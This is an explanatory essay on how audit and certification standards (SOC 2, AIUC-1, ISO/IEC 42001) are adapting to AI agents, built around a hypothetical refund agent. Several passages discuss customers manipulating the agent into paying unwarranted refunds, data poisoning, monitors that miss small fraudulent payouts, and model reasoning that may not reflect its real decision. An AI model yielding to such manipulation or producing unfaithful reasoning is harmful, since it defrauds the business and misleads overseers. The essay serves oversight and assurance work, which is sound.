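# How third-party assurance standards have adapted to new technologies, and what that predicts for AI agents

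## What an assurance standard is and how its lag can be measured

Third-party assurance is an outside party's examination of a company, reported for others such as customers, investors or regulators. An assurance standard is a published document that sets out how the outside party must carry out the examination, or what the company has to measure up to. The audit of financial statements is a familiar example, and a newer branch covers technology. A clinic that keeps its records with a cloud provider cannot inspect the provider's data centres and check who has the passwords, and a provider with thousands of customers could not let them all in. Instead, one accountant examines the provider and the customers read the accountant's report.

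In the United States, the usual report of this kind is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which an independent accountant signs under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It covers the company's controls, which are the procedures and settings the company relies on to prevent or catch problems. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, SOC reports date from 2011 and have since grown from a niche into one of the most popular examinations of their type.

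### One engagement from start to finish

OneTrust, whose software helps companies manage privacy and compliance, has posted a SOC 2 report on its website. The report covers October 2024 to September 2025.

OneTrust first wrote a description of the services it sells, the Microsoft Azure cloud they run on, its procedures, and its promises to customers, including that the service will be available 99.95% of the time in any month. A SOC 2 report need not cover all five of the standard's categories. This one covers security, availability and confidentiality, but not privacy or processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorization). OneTrust also drew up its own list of controls. Management then made a formal statement, called the assertion, that the description was accurate and that the controls were well designed and had worked throughout the year.

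The accounting firm Schellman tested those controls. Its staff questioned employees, watched procedures, and inspected records and system settings. For events that recur through the year, such as hiring, they usually checked a sample. Nearly every result reads "no exceptions noted". The exception was that one of the 25 new employees sampled had not completed security training on joining.

Schellman still gave a clean opinion in October 2025. It concluded that, in all material respects, the description was fair and the controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that OneTrust kept its promises. "Reasonable" means high confidence, short of a guarantee. "Material" allows for small failures, and Schellman evidently considered one missed course to be small.

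Then the report goes to customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators who know enough to interpret it. These readers also need to check the conditions attached to the opinion. Schellman did not test Microsoft's controls, so its opinion holds only if those controls work too. Mango Practice's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2026), a similar report on software for accounting firms, adds the condition that customers must operate certain controls of their own, which the auditor did not examine either. OneTrust stated that its promises did not depend on any customer controls.

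Both are Type 2 reports, which cover whether controls worked over a period of months and list the auditor's tests and results. A Type 1 report covers only the design of controls on one date. A company that wrote a sound procedure for departing staff last week could get a Type 1 report on it now, but could get a Type 2 report only after using the procedure for staff who left.

### Attestation and certification

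A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's statement about itself, measured against published criteria. In certification, a certifying body decides that an organisation or product meets a standard and usually issues a certificate with an expiry date. Organisations are certified in this way against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

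A customer who reads a certificate learns that the company passed, while a customer who reads a Type 2 report sees the description, the tests and the finding about the one untrained employee, and has to decide whether that finding matters. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants in the field avoid the word "compliance" for SOC 2. The same article explains that most vendors of SOC 2 preparation software cannot issue the reports they advertise because they are not accounting firms and need an accountant to sign.

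In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware said that "assurance" is a regulated term in many cases and that Caseware prefers "evaluation report". For AI, the terms are already being mixed. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, had joined to offer an "assurance certification" for AI systems and agents. A buyer cannot tell from that name whether to expect an opinion, a certificate or both, so it is safer to check who signs the document and what standard they used.

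### A criterion, a point of focus, a control and a test

Suppose an employee leaves and their old password still works. SOC 2 addresses this risk at several levels of detail, which are easy to confuse. The general wording below comes from the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the control is OneTrust's, and the test is Schellman's.

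| | Who writes it | What it comes to for a departed employee |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The AICPA | The company removes a user's credentials once the user no longer has authorization |
| Point of focus | The AICPA | A process exists to remove access when an individual no longer needs it |
| Control | The company | The relevant teams receive notice of each departure and revoke access as part of the termination process |
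| Test | The auditor | Inspect termination tickets and lists of system administrators for a sample of departed staff |

The company has to meet the criterion, CC6.2. The point of focus illustrates the criterion. The company and its auditor consider it, but the AICPA does not require them to assess every point, and management may adapt one that does not fit. Controls differ from company to company. OneTrust also links its personnel system to its login system, so that an account closes automatically when employment ends, and managers review the accounts every quarter. Schellman found no exceptions in any of these controls.

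No row of the table sets a deadline. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change* sets a stricter rule, giving state departments 24 hours to revoke access to every application and database as well as the network login. A company could write that deadline into its own control, and its auditor would then test for it. A company that allowed itself a week might also satisfy CC6.2, if the auditor judged a week suitable to the risk. Two companies with clean reports may therefore differ widely in how quickly they revoke access. Knowing that a standard "covers" a technology is of little use without seeing the controls and the tests.

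### Four layers that change separately

Anyone who asks when the standard adapted to a new technology has to say which text they mean. There are four layers.

The professional standard governs how an accountant plans the work, gathers evidence and words the opinion, whatever the subject. For SOC 2, the professional standard is the AICPA's attestation standards. They require the criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to the report's readers, but they contain no rules about passwords.

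The auditor measures the company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria and the company's description of its system against a separate set of criteria.

Guidance helps people apply the criteria. It includes the points of focus, the AICPA's SOC 2 guide, practice aids, and advice for the accountants who check other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* covers that advice.

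The last layer is practice, meaning what auditors actually do once they have the texts in hand.

In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus that accompany its Trust Services Criteria but left the criteria themselves unchanged, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). It added a point on threats to data recovery, prompted by ransomware, and extended those on access to cover accounts used by software as well as those of employees and contractors. Baker Tilly lists another addition, on recovering devices from people who no longer need them. The wording on old credentials also appears to have changed. The 2020 text refers to "an individual" who no longer requires access, whereas a later version reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC6.2-3 Prevents the Use of Credentials When No Longer Valid* mentions only credentials, which could belong to a person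 or a program. Cloudaware is a software vendor, so its copy is weaker evidence than the AICPA's own document.

The criteria themselves have hardly changed. The AICPA published a draft in September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017), and issued the criteria in 2017. Mango Practice's auditor was still applying them in January 2026. A draft replacement is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

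Audit practice can change, and get worse, while the text of a standard stays the same. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that software vendors who promise fast and easy reports may be pushing auditors to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. Both have an interest in the matter because their firms compete with the cheap providers, and the article gives no count of such reports. Their testimony is still a reason not to assume that auditors apply a new criterion as its drafters intended.

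### An agent that issues refunds

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools with limited human approval of each step. For example, an online shop might use one to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the complaint with the shop's refund policy and instructs the payment system to return $40, without any employee seeing the case. If the same model only drafted a reply for a clerk to approve and send, it would not be acting as an agent in this sense. A fixed script that refunds every return under $20 would not be an agent either, because it doesn't use an AI model.

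Agent oversight means the controls that limit, record, review and stop what an agent does. For the shop, these might be:

- an account of the agent's own, so that its refunds do not appear under a clerk's name
- permission to refund up to $100 per order, and no permission to change a customer's bank details
- a log of each message, each decision and each instruction to the payment system
- tests before launch and after every change of model, including fake customers who try to talk the agent into paying
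- a human who approves anything above the limit, and another who can switch the agent off

Just as the shop has to cancel a departed employee's credentials, it has to cancel an agent's credentials when it replaces the agent. But most of the list has little to do with departures or passwords. An agent with valid credentials, working within its permissions, can still send $90 to a customer who falsely claimed the lamp was broken.

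If the shop rents the agent from a software company, the two split responsibility much as Mango and its customers do. The software company might run the tests and keep the logs while the shop sets the $100 limit. An auditor could then give the software company a clean SOC 2 report without checking the limit, on the stated assumption that the shop had chosen a sensible one.

### Five dates and a lag

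A lag is the time from a technology's first ordinary commercial use to some later event. Five dates are enough to describe how assurance catches up with a technology:

1. First ordinary commercial use: companies outside the technology industry can buy the technology as a normal product, and run routine work on it.
2. First official guidance: the body responsible for the standard publishes something on how to apply it to the technology.
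3. Issued standard: the body publishes a final text. An exposure draft, which is a proposal open for comment, does not count.
4. Effective date: practitioners have to use the new text.
5. Common appearance in reports: a customer who opens a typical report finds relevant controls and tests in it.

The choice of end point can change a measured lag by years. In early 2026 the AICPA proposed changes to its attestation standards, including new sections on sustainability reporting. WICPA's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* (2026) places adoption in 2027. The draft's effective date is 15 June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*, although accountants may adopt the text early. The lag to the issued standard is therefore about two years shorter than the lag to the effective date, and both are valid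 measures. The date when a standard becomes common in reports is the hardest to establish, because most SOC 2 reports are shared privately.

The start date is harder to determine, because no committee announces it. If the SOC reports of 2011 were the accountants' response to cloud computing, the lag was eleven years counting from 2000, by which time Salesforce was selling business software over the web, or five years counting from 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and servers. For AI agents, the start date could be March 2023, when the experimental program AutoGPT began using a language model to work through tasks with little supervision, or October 2024, when Salesforce put its Agentforce customer-service agents on general sale. These dates are about a year and a half apart, which is a large error if the lag itself turns out to be three or four years.

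An earlier start date makes standard-setters look slower, so a writer can pick the date that suits their argument. Inconsistent start dates can also bias a forecast. If the lags of past technologies are measured from invention but the lag for agents is measured from commercial sale, the predicted date will be too late. The remedy is to use the same rule for every technology and give a range where the year is disputed.

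### Form, timing and effect

Whether assurance will "adapt" to agents can be split into three questions. The first is what form the change will take, since oversight of the refund agent could enter through a new point of focus, a new criterion, a separate certificate or a legal requirement. The second is when the change will happen, which the five dates measure. The third is whether fewer wrong refunds will go out as a result.

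Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The form and year (2022) of the AICPA's point of focus on data recovery are known, but they don't show whether companies have since recovered better from ransomware. Dated documents can settle the question of form and most of the question of timing. Measuring effect requires comparing losses or incidents between companies that came under a standard and companies that did not. That comparison is hard to make fairly because companies that are already careful may be the most willing to pay for an audit.

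## The view that existing criteria can absorb agents

The AICPA and the large accounting firms expect audit reports to cover oversight of agents under the criteria auditors already apply, with new guidance added as needed. On this view, the refund agent is another piece of software with a login, a kind of system auditors have examined for years. Baker Tilly advises companies to bring AI risks into the existing SOC 2 framework. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) argues that AI systems have authentication, user access controls and infrastructure like any other system, so the firm's auditors would apply the same principles to them. It adds that the attestation standards do not allow auditors to depart from normal procedure because of AI.

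### Why the criteria might last

Most of the criteria state a result and leave the method open. CC6.2, for instance, covers the removal of a user's old credentials without mentioning passwords or employment, so it can apply to a contractor's badge or to the digital key a refund agent uses to log into the payment system. The word "user" fits an agent slightly awkwardly, but the AICPA's 2022 points of focus on access already extend to accounts used by software. The Massachusetts 24-hour rule, by contrast, applies only when someone's employment changes. Agents are not employed, so a shop that copied the rule word for word would have no deadline for an agent it had replaced.

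The criteria also require a company to keep looking for new risks. They build on a general framework of internal control from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), and Baker Tilly fits AI risks into that framework's five components. Under one of these, risk assessment, the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to identify and assess changes that could significantly affect its controls. Letting an agent issue refunds is surely such a change. A company that did so without asking whether customers could talk the agent into paying would fail to meet criteria that the AICPA issued in 2017, when hardly anyone had heard of this risk. This is probably the best argument for the AICPA's position, because it doesn't depend on the drafters having foreseen the technology.

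The Trust Services Criteria also have a procedural advantage. An accountant may give an opinion only against suitable criteria, and the attestation standards treat criteria from the AICPA's designated committee, including these, as suitable by definition. With criteria from elsewhere, the accountant may first have to judge whether they are suitable. An auditor could therefore already examine the refund agent under the Trust Services Criteria.

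Keeping to one standard would also save buyers work. Large companies increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits to evaluate a vendor's security, according to *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026). If a vendor's hosting, payroll module and refund agent each came with a report under a different standard, the buyer would have to learn three formats and work out where they overlapped. Vendors would have more work too. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) AICPA 2017 Trust Services Criteria (TSC)* (2026) takes 30 pages to match one catalogue of security controls to the 2017 criteria, and somebody has to write and maintain a similar document for every standard a company adds. However, none of the firms quantifies the saving, and it is of little use if the familiar report leaves out what the buyer wanted to know about the agent.

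These firms sell SOC 2 reports, so they have a financial interest in the argument. Schellman's interest is weaker because it is also an ISO certification body and could sell certificates instead. The AICPA has also hedged, with its joint certification for AI systems and agents. But its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, expects AI evaluations to resemble SOC engagements in some respects, whatever they are called.

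### The refund agent under the current criteria

Suppose the shop starts handling returns for other retailers, and they want a SOC 2 report from it. In *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか*, a Japanese article on how to audit agents that borrow human identities, 三村 (2026) identifies the criteria on access (CC6.1 to CC6.3), change management (CC8.1) and vendors (CC9.2) as the ones to re-examine. Monitoring (mainly CC7.2) belongs on that list too. The requirements below are the AICPA's, and their application to the shop is an illustration.

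The access criteria are the easiest to apply to an agent. The shop has to register and authorize the agent before giving it credentials, limit its access to what the job needs, and cancel the credentials when it retires the agent. An auditor would look for the agent on the list of accounts, ask who approved it, and check the payment system's settings to confirm that the agent can't refund more than $100 or edit bank details.

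This can go wrong when an agent uses a person's identity. If the shop had let the agent use a clerk's login to save time, the reviewer would see only a current employee with suitable permissions in the quarterly access review. The problem might surface only when the clerk left. The shop would then have to either close the account, which would stop the refunds, or leave a former employee's login active.

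Under CC6.3, companies should also consider segregation of duties, which means the person who approves a payment should not also make it. The agent does both. The shop could point out that a human approves refunds over $100, but the auditor would have to decide whether that is enough when thousands fall below the limit.

CC8.1 requires the shop to authorize, test, approve and document changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. For an ordinary program, that mostly means new code. The agent's behaviour can also change when somebody edits its written instructions, revises the refund policy it reads or switches it to a newer model. Adding one sentence that tells it to be generous to regular customers could alter more refunds than a new release of the website. The criterion covers that sentence whether it counts as software or as a procedure.

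The auditor would take a sample of change records and look for test results and an approval in each. In 2022 the AICPA added two points of focus on change management. EY describes them as covering software patches and, for reports that include availability, resilience. Neither is about a change of model. A sample of the shop's records also can't include a change the shop never recorded, such as an update the model's supplier made on its own servers.

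That gap falls under the vendor criterion, CC9.2, which requires the shop to assess and manage risks from vendors and business partners. Because the shop rents its model from an AI company, it would need to review any assurance reports that company has, and it would benefit from a contract that promises notice before the model changes. The shop could then record the update and test it like any other change. The auditor can read the contract and the shop's review, but usually won't examine the AI company itself, just as Schellman did not test Microsoft's controls when it audited OneTrust.

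Under CC7.2 the shop has to monitor its systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts or errors, and work out whether they are security events. It might set an alert for any hour when the agent pays out twice the usual amount. The auditor would check that the alert worked and that somebody followed it up. The alert could catch a gang using a phrase that made the agent pay every time, but it would probably miss a steady trickle of $90 refunds for lamps that were never broken, since each one is an authorized payment of a normal size.

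The criteria cover wrong refunds under processing integrity, which is an optional category. Schellman considers this category very pertinent to AI systems because companies would want to catch and correct bad outputs, including those from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true). It also notes that the category is typically one of the rarest in SOC 2 reports. If the shop chose security alone, its auditor could issue a clean opinion without comparing any refund with the refund policy. A retailer that cares about the agent's decisions should probably check which categories the report covers before looking for any mention of AI.

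### The October 2026 draft

On 28 October 2026 the AICPA announced a proposed rewrite of the criteria (Targeted News Service). The draft would merge overlapping concepts, drop unneeded criteria, add requirements in areas that need more attention and make the wording consistent (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The new criteria are to be specific to SOC 2 and SOC 3 engagements, according to KPMG's notice for a training webcast, *The future of SOC reporting*. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version for general release. The present criteria also have to serve other examinations, including one on supply chains that the AICPA introduced in March 2020. This may help explain why they are so general.

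The draft addresses AI by adding points of focus on seven topics. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, since companies could implement a topic such as model monitoring in many ways.

| Topic in the draft | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| AI governance | A named manager answers for the agent and decides what it may do |
| Model monitoring | Staff track how often the agent gets refunds wrong and notice if the rate rises |
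| Prompt manipulation | The shop tests whether a customer's message can talk the agent out of its policy |
| Data poisoning | The shop controls who can alter the past cases and policy documents the agent relies on |
| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | Customers learn that an AI system wrote the reply |
| Management of training data | If the shop trains a model on old complaints, it checks their source and removes personal details |
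| Risks from automated decision-making | The shop considers whom a wrong refusal would hurt, and offers a human review |

Umesh describes all seven topics as points of focus rather than criteria, and does not mention agents by name. The draft also proposes some new requirements, which Umesh does not list, so one of them could concern AI.

Most of the seven topics would apply equally well to a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that pays out money. Prompt manipulation and automated decisions come closest to the refund agent's specific risks. The topics do not include the agent's separate identity, spending limit or off switch, so auditors would still have to assess these under the general criteria.

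Supporters of the existing criteria can point to the draft as proof that the system works. The AICPA can add a topic when a threat appears, as it did in 2022 after the rise in ransomware, and companies don't have to learn a new standard. Amy Pawlicki, the AICPA vice president responsible for assurance, said the revisions should "refine criteria so they can adapt to rapidly evolving technologies". A sceptic could answer that the AICPA would not need seven new topics if auditors were already finding these risks through the general wording. Both may be right, because the duty to assess risks covered prompt manipulation in principle, but an auditor who had never heard of it could easily have missed it.

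If the AICPA approves the draft after comments close in January 2027, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies could adopt them earlier. Customers may not see the effect until 2029. If "starting" refers to the period the report covers, a company on OneTrust's October-to-September cycle would first have to use the new criteria for the year beginning in October 2028, and its customers would get the report around October 2029. Customers of a company that reports on calendar years would get theirs in early 2029.

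### System descriptions and financial audits

In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed updating its separate criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

The description matters for agents because readers learn from it what the auditor examined. A company that describes its system as "refund-processing software" may be accurate, but the retailers it serves would not guess that a language model decides who gets a refund. KPMG lists the description, risk assessment and the audit team's competence among the areas where AI may affect a SOC report. An explicit requirement to disclose agents in the description might help readers more than another point of focus would, since SOC 2 reports usually present controls against the criteria and omit the points of focus.

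The AICPA took a similar approach to financial statement audits in October 2026, when it issued a practice aid, a form of guidance that doesn't change the underlying standards. The aid covers companies that use AI in their financial reporting or controls and auditors who use it in their own work (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*). Under the guidance, auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business, and should distinguish AI from standard automation (Bacudo 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

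That distinction matters for auditing the shop. A script that refunds every return under $20 treats similar cases the same way, so an auditor can learn a lot from one well-chosen test, but the agent may refund one customer and refuse another who sent nearly the same complaint. The practice aid lists hallucinations, bias and problems of explainability among the risks, and it leaves the auditor responsible for the opinion whatever tools the firm uses. The AICPA says it will add more on how to evaluate audit evidence when a company uses AI, which would be the most useful part for the shop's auditor.

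### Two clean reports with different tests behind them

The main objection to relying on the existing criteria is that auditors had to improvise before the draft. Schellman described its advice on AI in financial reporting as an attempt to fill gaps in the attestation standards. For other AI systems, it said what it would do "right now", which was to assess the risk, plan the audit around it and gather enough evidence. Few auditors would dispute those steps, but two auditors could follow them and still test very different things.

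Bacudo mentions AICPA guidance from the past year, issued before the draft, on how a service company's use of AI may affect SOC 2 engagements and SOC 1 engagements (which cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting). Yet Schellman's article, updated in April 2026, still says there was no authoritative AICPA guidance to cite. The guidance may have come out after April, or Schellman may have left sentences from 2023 in place. Either way, auditors seem to have worked without it until late 2025 at the earliest.

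Suppose companies A and B run the same refund agent and choose the same SOC 2 categories. Company A's auditor checks the agent's credentials and reads the record of its last model upgrade. Company B's auditor does the same, then sends the agent 200 fake complaints and compares 60 real refunds with the refund policy. Neither auditor finds a problem, so both companies receive a clean opinion. A customer who reads the lists of tests in the two Type 2 reports will see the difference, but a purchasing department that only asks for a clean SOC 2 report won't. It is hard to know how often this happens because most of the reports are private.

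The objection is awkward for the AICPA because the criteria last for the same reason they draw the objection, which is that they state only results. Such a criterion can still apply when the technology changes, but each auditor has to decide how much proof of the result is enough.

Supporters can reply that common points of focus would narrow the difference. TrustNet, a security assessment firm, explains that a company and its assessor may set aside an irrelevant point only after considering it. Under the 2027 criteria, company A's auditor would at least have to consider prompt manipulation and have a reason for not testing it. A peer reviewer, an accountant who checks other firms' work, could then ask to see that reason.

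That would be a real but limited improvement. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the outcome still depends on whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Umesh also doesn't report any minimum number of tests or tolerable error rate in the new points. Company A's auditor might try to trick the agent once, while company B's auditor might try 200 times.

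Making auditors' work more alike is also risky. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has been monitoring firms that perform SOC 2 engagements, and that one of its concerns is identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that ignore the client's particular risks. If software vendors turn the seven AI topics into seven stock controls, most reports could soon mention prompt manipulation even if few auditors had looked at it closely. The new points will therefore probably do much more to standardize which topics auditors cover than to improve how thoroughly they test them. The AICPA could encourage thorough testing in its SOC 2 guide by showing what an adequate test would be for an agent that can refund $100 and for one that can refund $10,000.

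## The view that agents need a standard of their own

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and its supporters argue that an agent's risk lies mainly in its behaviour, so an outside party has to test the agent itself. An auditor who has checked the refund agent's credentials and read its change records still doesn't know whether a customer can talk it into giving a refund it shouldn't.

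Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC's standard, points out that an agent may act differently each time it runs and can take instructions from people the company has no reason to trust. The refund agent has both problems, and its messages come from strangers who want money. A sample of last year's refunds would show how the agent treated past customers, but little about how it would respond to a fraudster it hasn't yet encountered. A tester can play that fraudster, which is far easier with an agent than with a human clerk because an agent can handle 5,000 fake complaints overnight.

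Supporters also argue that accountants revise their standards too slowly. AIUC revises its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter. The AICPA's draft criteria would not bind companies until the end of 2027, and AIUC should have issued about four more versions by then. If a new trick for fooling payment agents spread in February 2027, AIUC could require a test for it that spring. The AICPA could publish guidance just as fast, but that would not require auditors to run the test.

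Neither argument quite proves that agents need a separate standard. A SOC 2 auditor can send the agent fake complaints, as company B's auditor did, but SOC 2 leaves this to the auditor's judgement. AIUC, by contrast, won't issue a certificate until the agent has gone through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

### What AIUC-1 covers and who wrote it

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to insure, audit and certify agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the controls correspond to published lists of known attacks on AI systems. For the refund agent, the safety controls include tests of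 whether it sticks to its job, and the reliability controls include tests for hallucinations and misuse of the payment system.

AIUC wrote the standard with outside contributors. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud services, lists itself, Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE, the law firm Orrick, Google Cloud, Cisco and MongoDB among them. A consortium of corporate security leaders supports the standard. The consortium had more than 60 members in February 2026 and has since passed 250, according to KPMG.

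That support has some value because many of these people will have to decide whether their own companies can use agents. But it is not independent evidence that the standard works. The Cloud Security Alliance helped write AIUC-1, and since June 2026 it has let certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of providers. Fortune also lists former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB among AIUC's investors.

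The Cloud Security Alliance has its own AI standard, but AIUC-1 differs in making adversarial testing part of the certification. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has the auditor look for records of adversarial testing by independent specialists and confirm that audits happen at least once a year.

### How a company gets a certificate

If the shop applied for a certificate, it would go through roughly the steps below. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

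1. The shop settles which agent to put forward, usually starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the shop's policies, documents and safeguards, then help the shop to close them.
3. An auditor accredited by AIUC examines the controls, including production code, configuration and logs.
4. AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios against the agent, which it bases on real incidents.
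5. AIUC reviews the auditor's evidence and the test results, and issues the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the controls again after a year.

The standard itself requires outside testing for hallucinations at least every three months for agents that generate text or speech. This is requirement D002, which is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*.

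Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first firm AIUC authorized as an auditor. Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind followed. A new firm can start with provisional accreditation while it completes a witness audit, a real audit done under observation. Sensiba (2026) reports that it went through this stage and received full accreditation on 4 November 2026.

AIUC used an unauthorized refund as an example in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The table applies that example to the shop. Its last row comes from an appendix to the same document.

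| What the shop wants | Matching evidence under AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| The agent uses only the payment tools it needs | Settings that authorize and validate each tool (D003.1) |
| It cannot refund more than $100 | Rate or transaction limits (D003.2) |
| Staff can see what it did | Records of each use of a tool (D003.3) |
| It stays within its limits under pressure | An independent test that attempts unauthorized actions (D004.1) |
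| A human approves large refunds | Human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4), a supplemental control |
| A human can stop it | Intervention mechanisms (C009), an optional requirement |

This is much more specific than the AICPA's draft. But the last two rows are surprising, because a company can apparently earn the certificate without an off switch or a human approver in the audit's scope, and many buyers would expect to find those controls first. A retailer that relies on the shop's certificate should ask which optional requirements the shop selected.

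Some models write out their reasoning before they act. AIUC also sensibly advises against treating this text as an explanation of the decision, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If the agent paid $90 for an unbroken lamp, the auditor should look at the customer's message, the policy the agent retrieved, the instruction it sent to the payment system and any human approval.

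### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced their joint "assurance certification". According to Bramwell, the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

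The two parts complement each other fairly well. SOC 2 covers the company's general controls, while AIUC-1 covers the agent, including the tools it can use and how it responds to attacks. A retailer that got both for the shop would learn that former employees can't alter the refund policy and that testers tried to trick the agent.

It is less certain who will sign what. The simplest arrangement would be the present one, in which the accountant issues a SOC 2 opinion and AIUC issues a certificate. The most important open question about the offering is whether the accountant's opinion will also cover the behavioural tests.

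If the accountant's opinion covers only the controls, it could be clean even if the agent paid half the fake customers, and the retailer would have to rely on AIUC for the test results. If the opinion also covers the tests, the accountant would need evidence about them, for instance from watching AIUC run them, repeating some and checking how AIUC scored the answers. The accountant might also have to judge whether AIUC-1 is suitable as a set of criteria, since the automatic approval described earlier applies to criteria from the AICPA's own committee. A weaker option would be for the accountant to confirm that AIUC ran the tests but give no opinion on the results. Buyers could easily mistake this for an opinion that covers the results.

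The product's name blurs the distinction between certification and assurance. In July, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board not to treat the two terms as synonyms, but three months later AIUC used both in the name of one product.

### ISO/IEC 42001, its certifiers and NIST

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for correcting problems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which the certifier first reviews the system's documents and design, then evaluates how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

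The shop could hold this certificate while its agent got 3% of refunds wrong, if staff measured the errors and dealt with them under a sound procedure. Sensiba correctly criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 for not measuring whether a given agent's safeguards work. But an AIUC-1 certificate for the refund agent would provide little information about the shop's eleven other agents, or about who decides when to retire one. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates. Some companies already hold both. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for auditors, added AIUC-1 to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

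ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 differ more clearly in who checks the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including how competent their auditors must be and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. BSI, the British standards and certification company, says three such bodies have accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also audits controls for AIUC-1, but its accreditation for that work comes from AIUC, which has no outside accreditor.

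AIUC's youth should not count heavily against it, because the ISO system also had a gap at the start. The American accreditation body, ANAB, approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so early certifiers worked under the general rules for certifying management systems. AIUC could also close its gap later by handing accreditation to an outside body once enough auditors have joined.

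The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might eventually offer a public alternative, but so far it has mostly produced guidance and drafts. Its AI Risk Management Framework has no direct route to certification, as Zeltser notes. In 2025 it published a draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers the overlap between AI risk and cybersecurity. In August of that year it proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents, and in February 2026 it opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative. AIUC-1 could draw on this work, as it already draws on the framework, but an auditor could not certify the refund agent against controls that are only proposed.

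### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. An accountant who designed a client's controls normally may not give an opinion on them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and the ratings were too high.

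AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies and insures a careless company, AIUC loses money when that company's agent pays the wrong people. Rajiv Dattani of AIUC and a guest from Schellman make the same case in the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, and tie the insurance to Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share a risk. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument about AI developers, but it would make liability insurance compulsory, and it objects to developers choosing their own auditors, as companies seeking AIUC-1 certification do.

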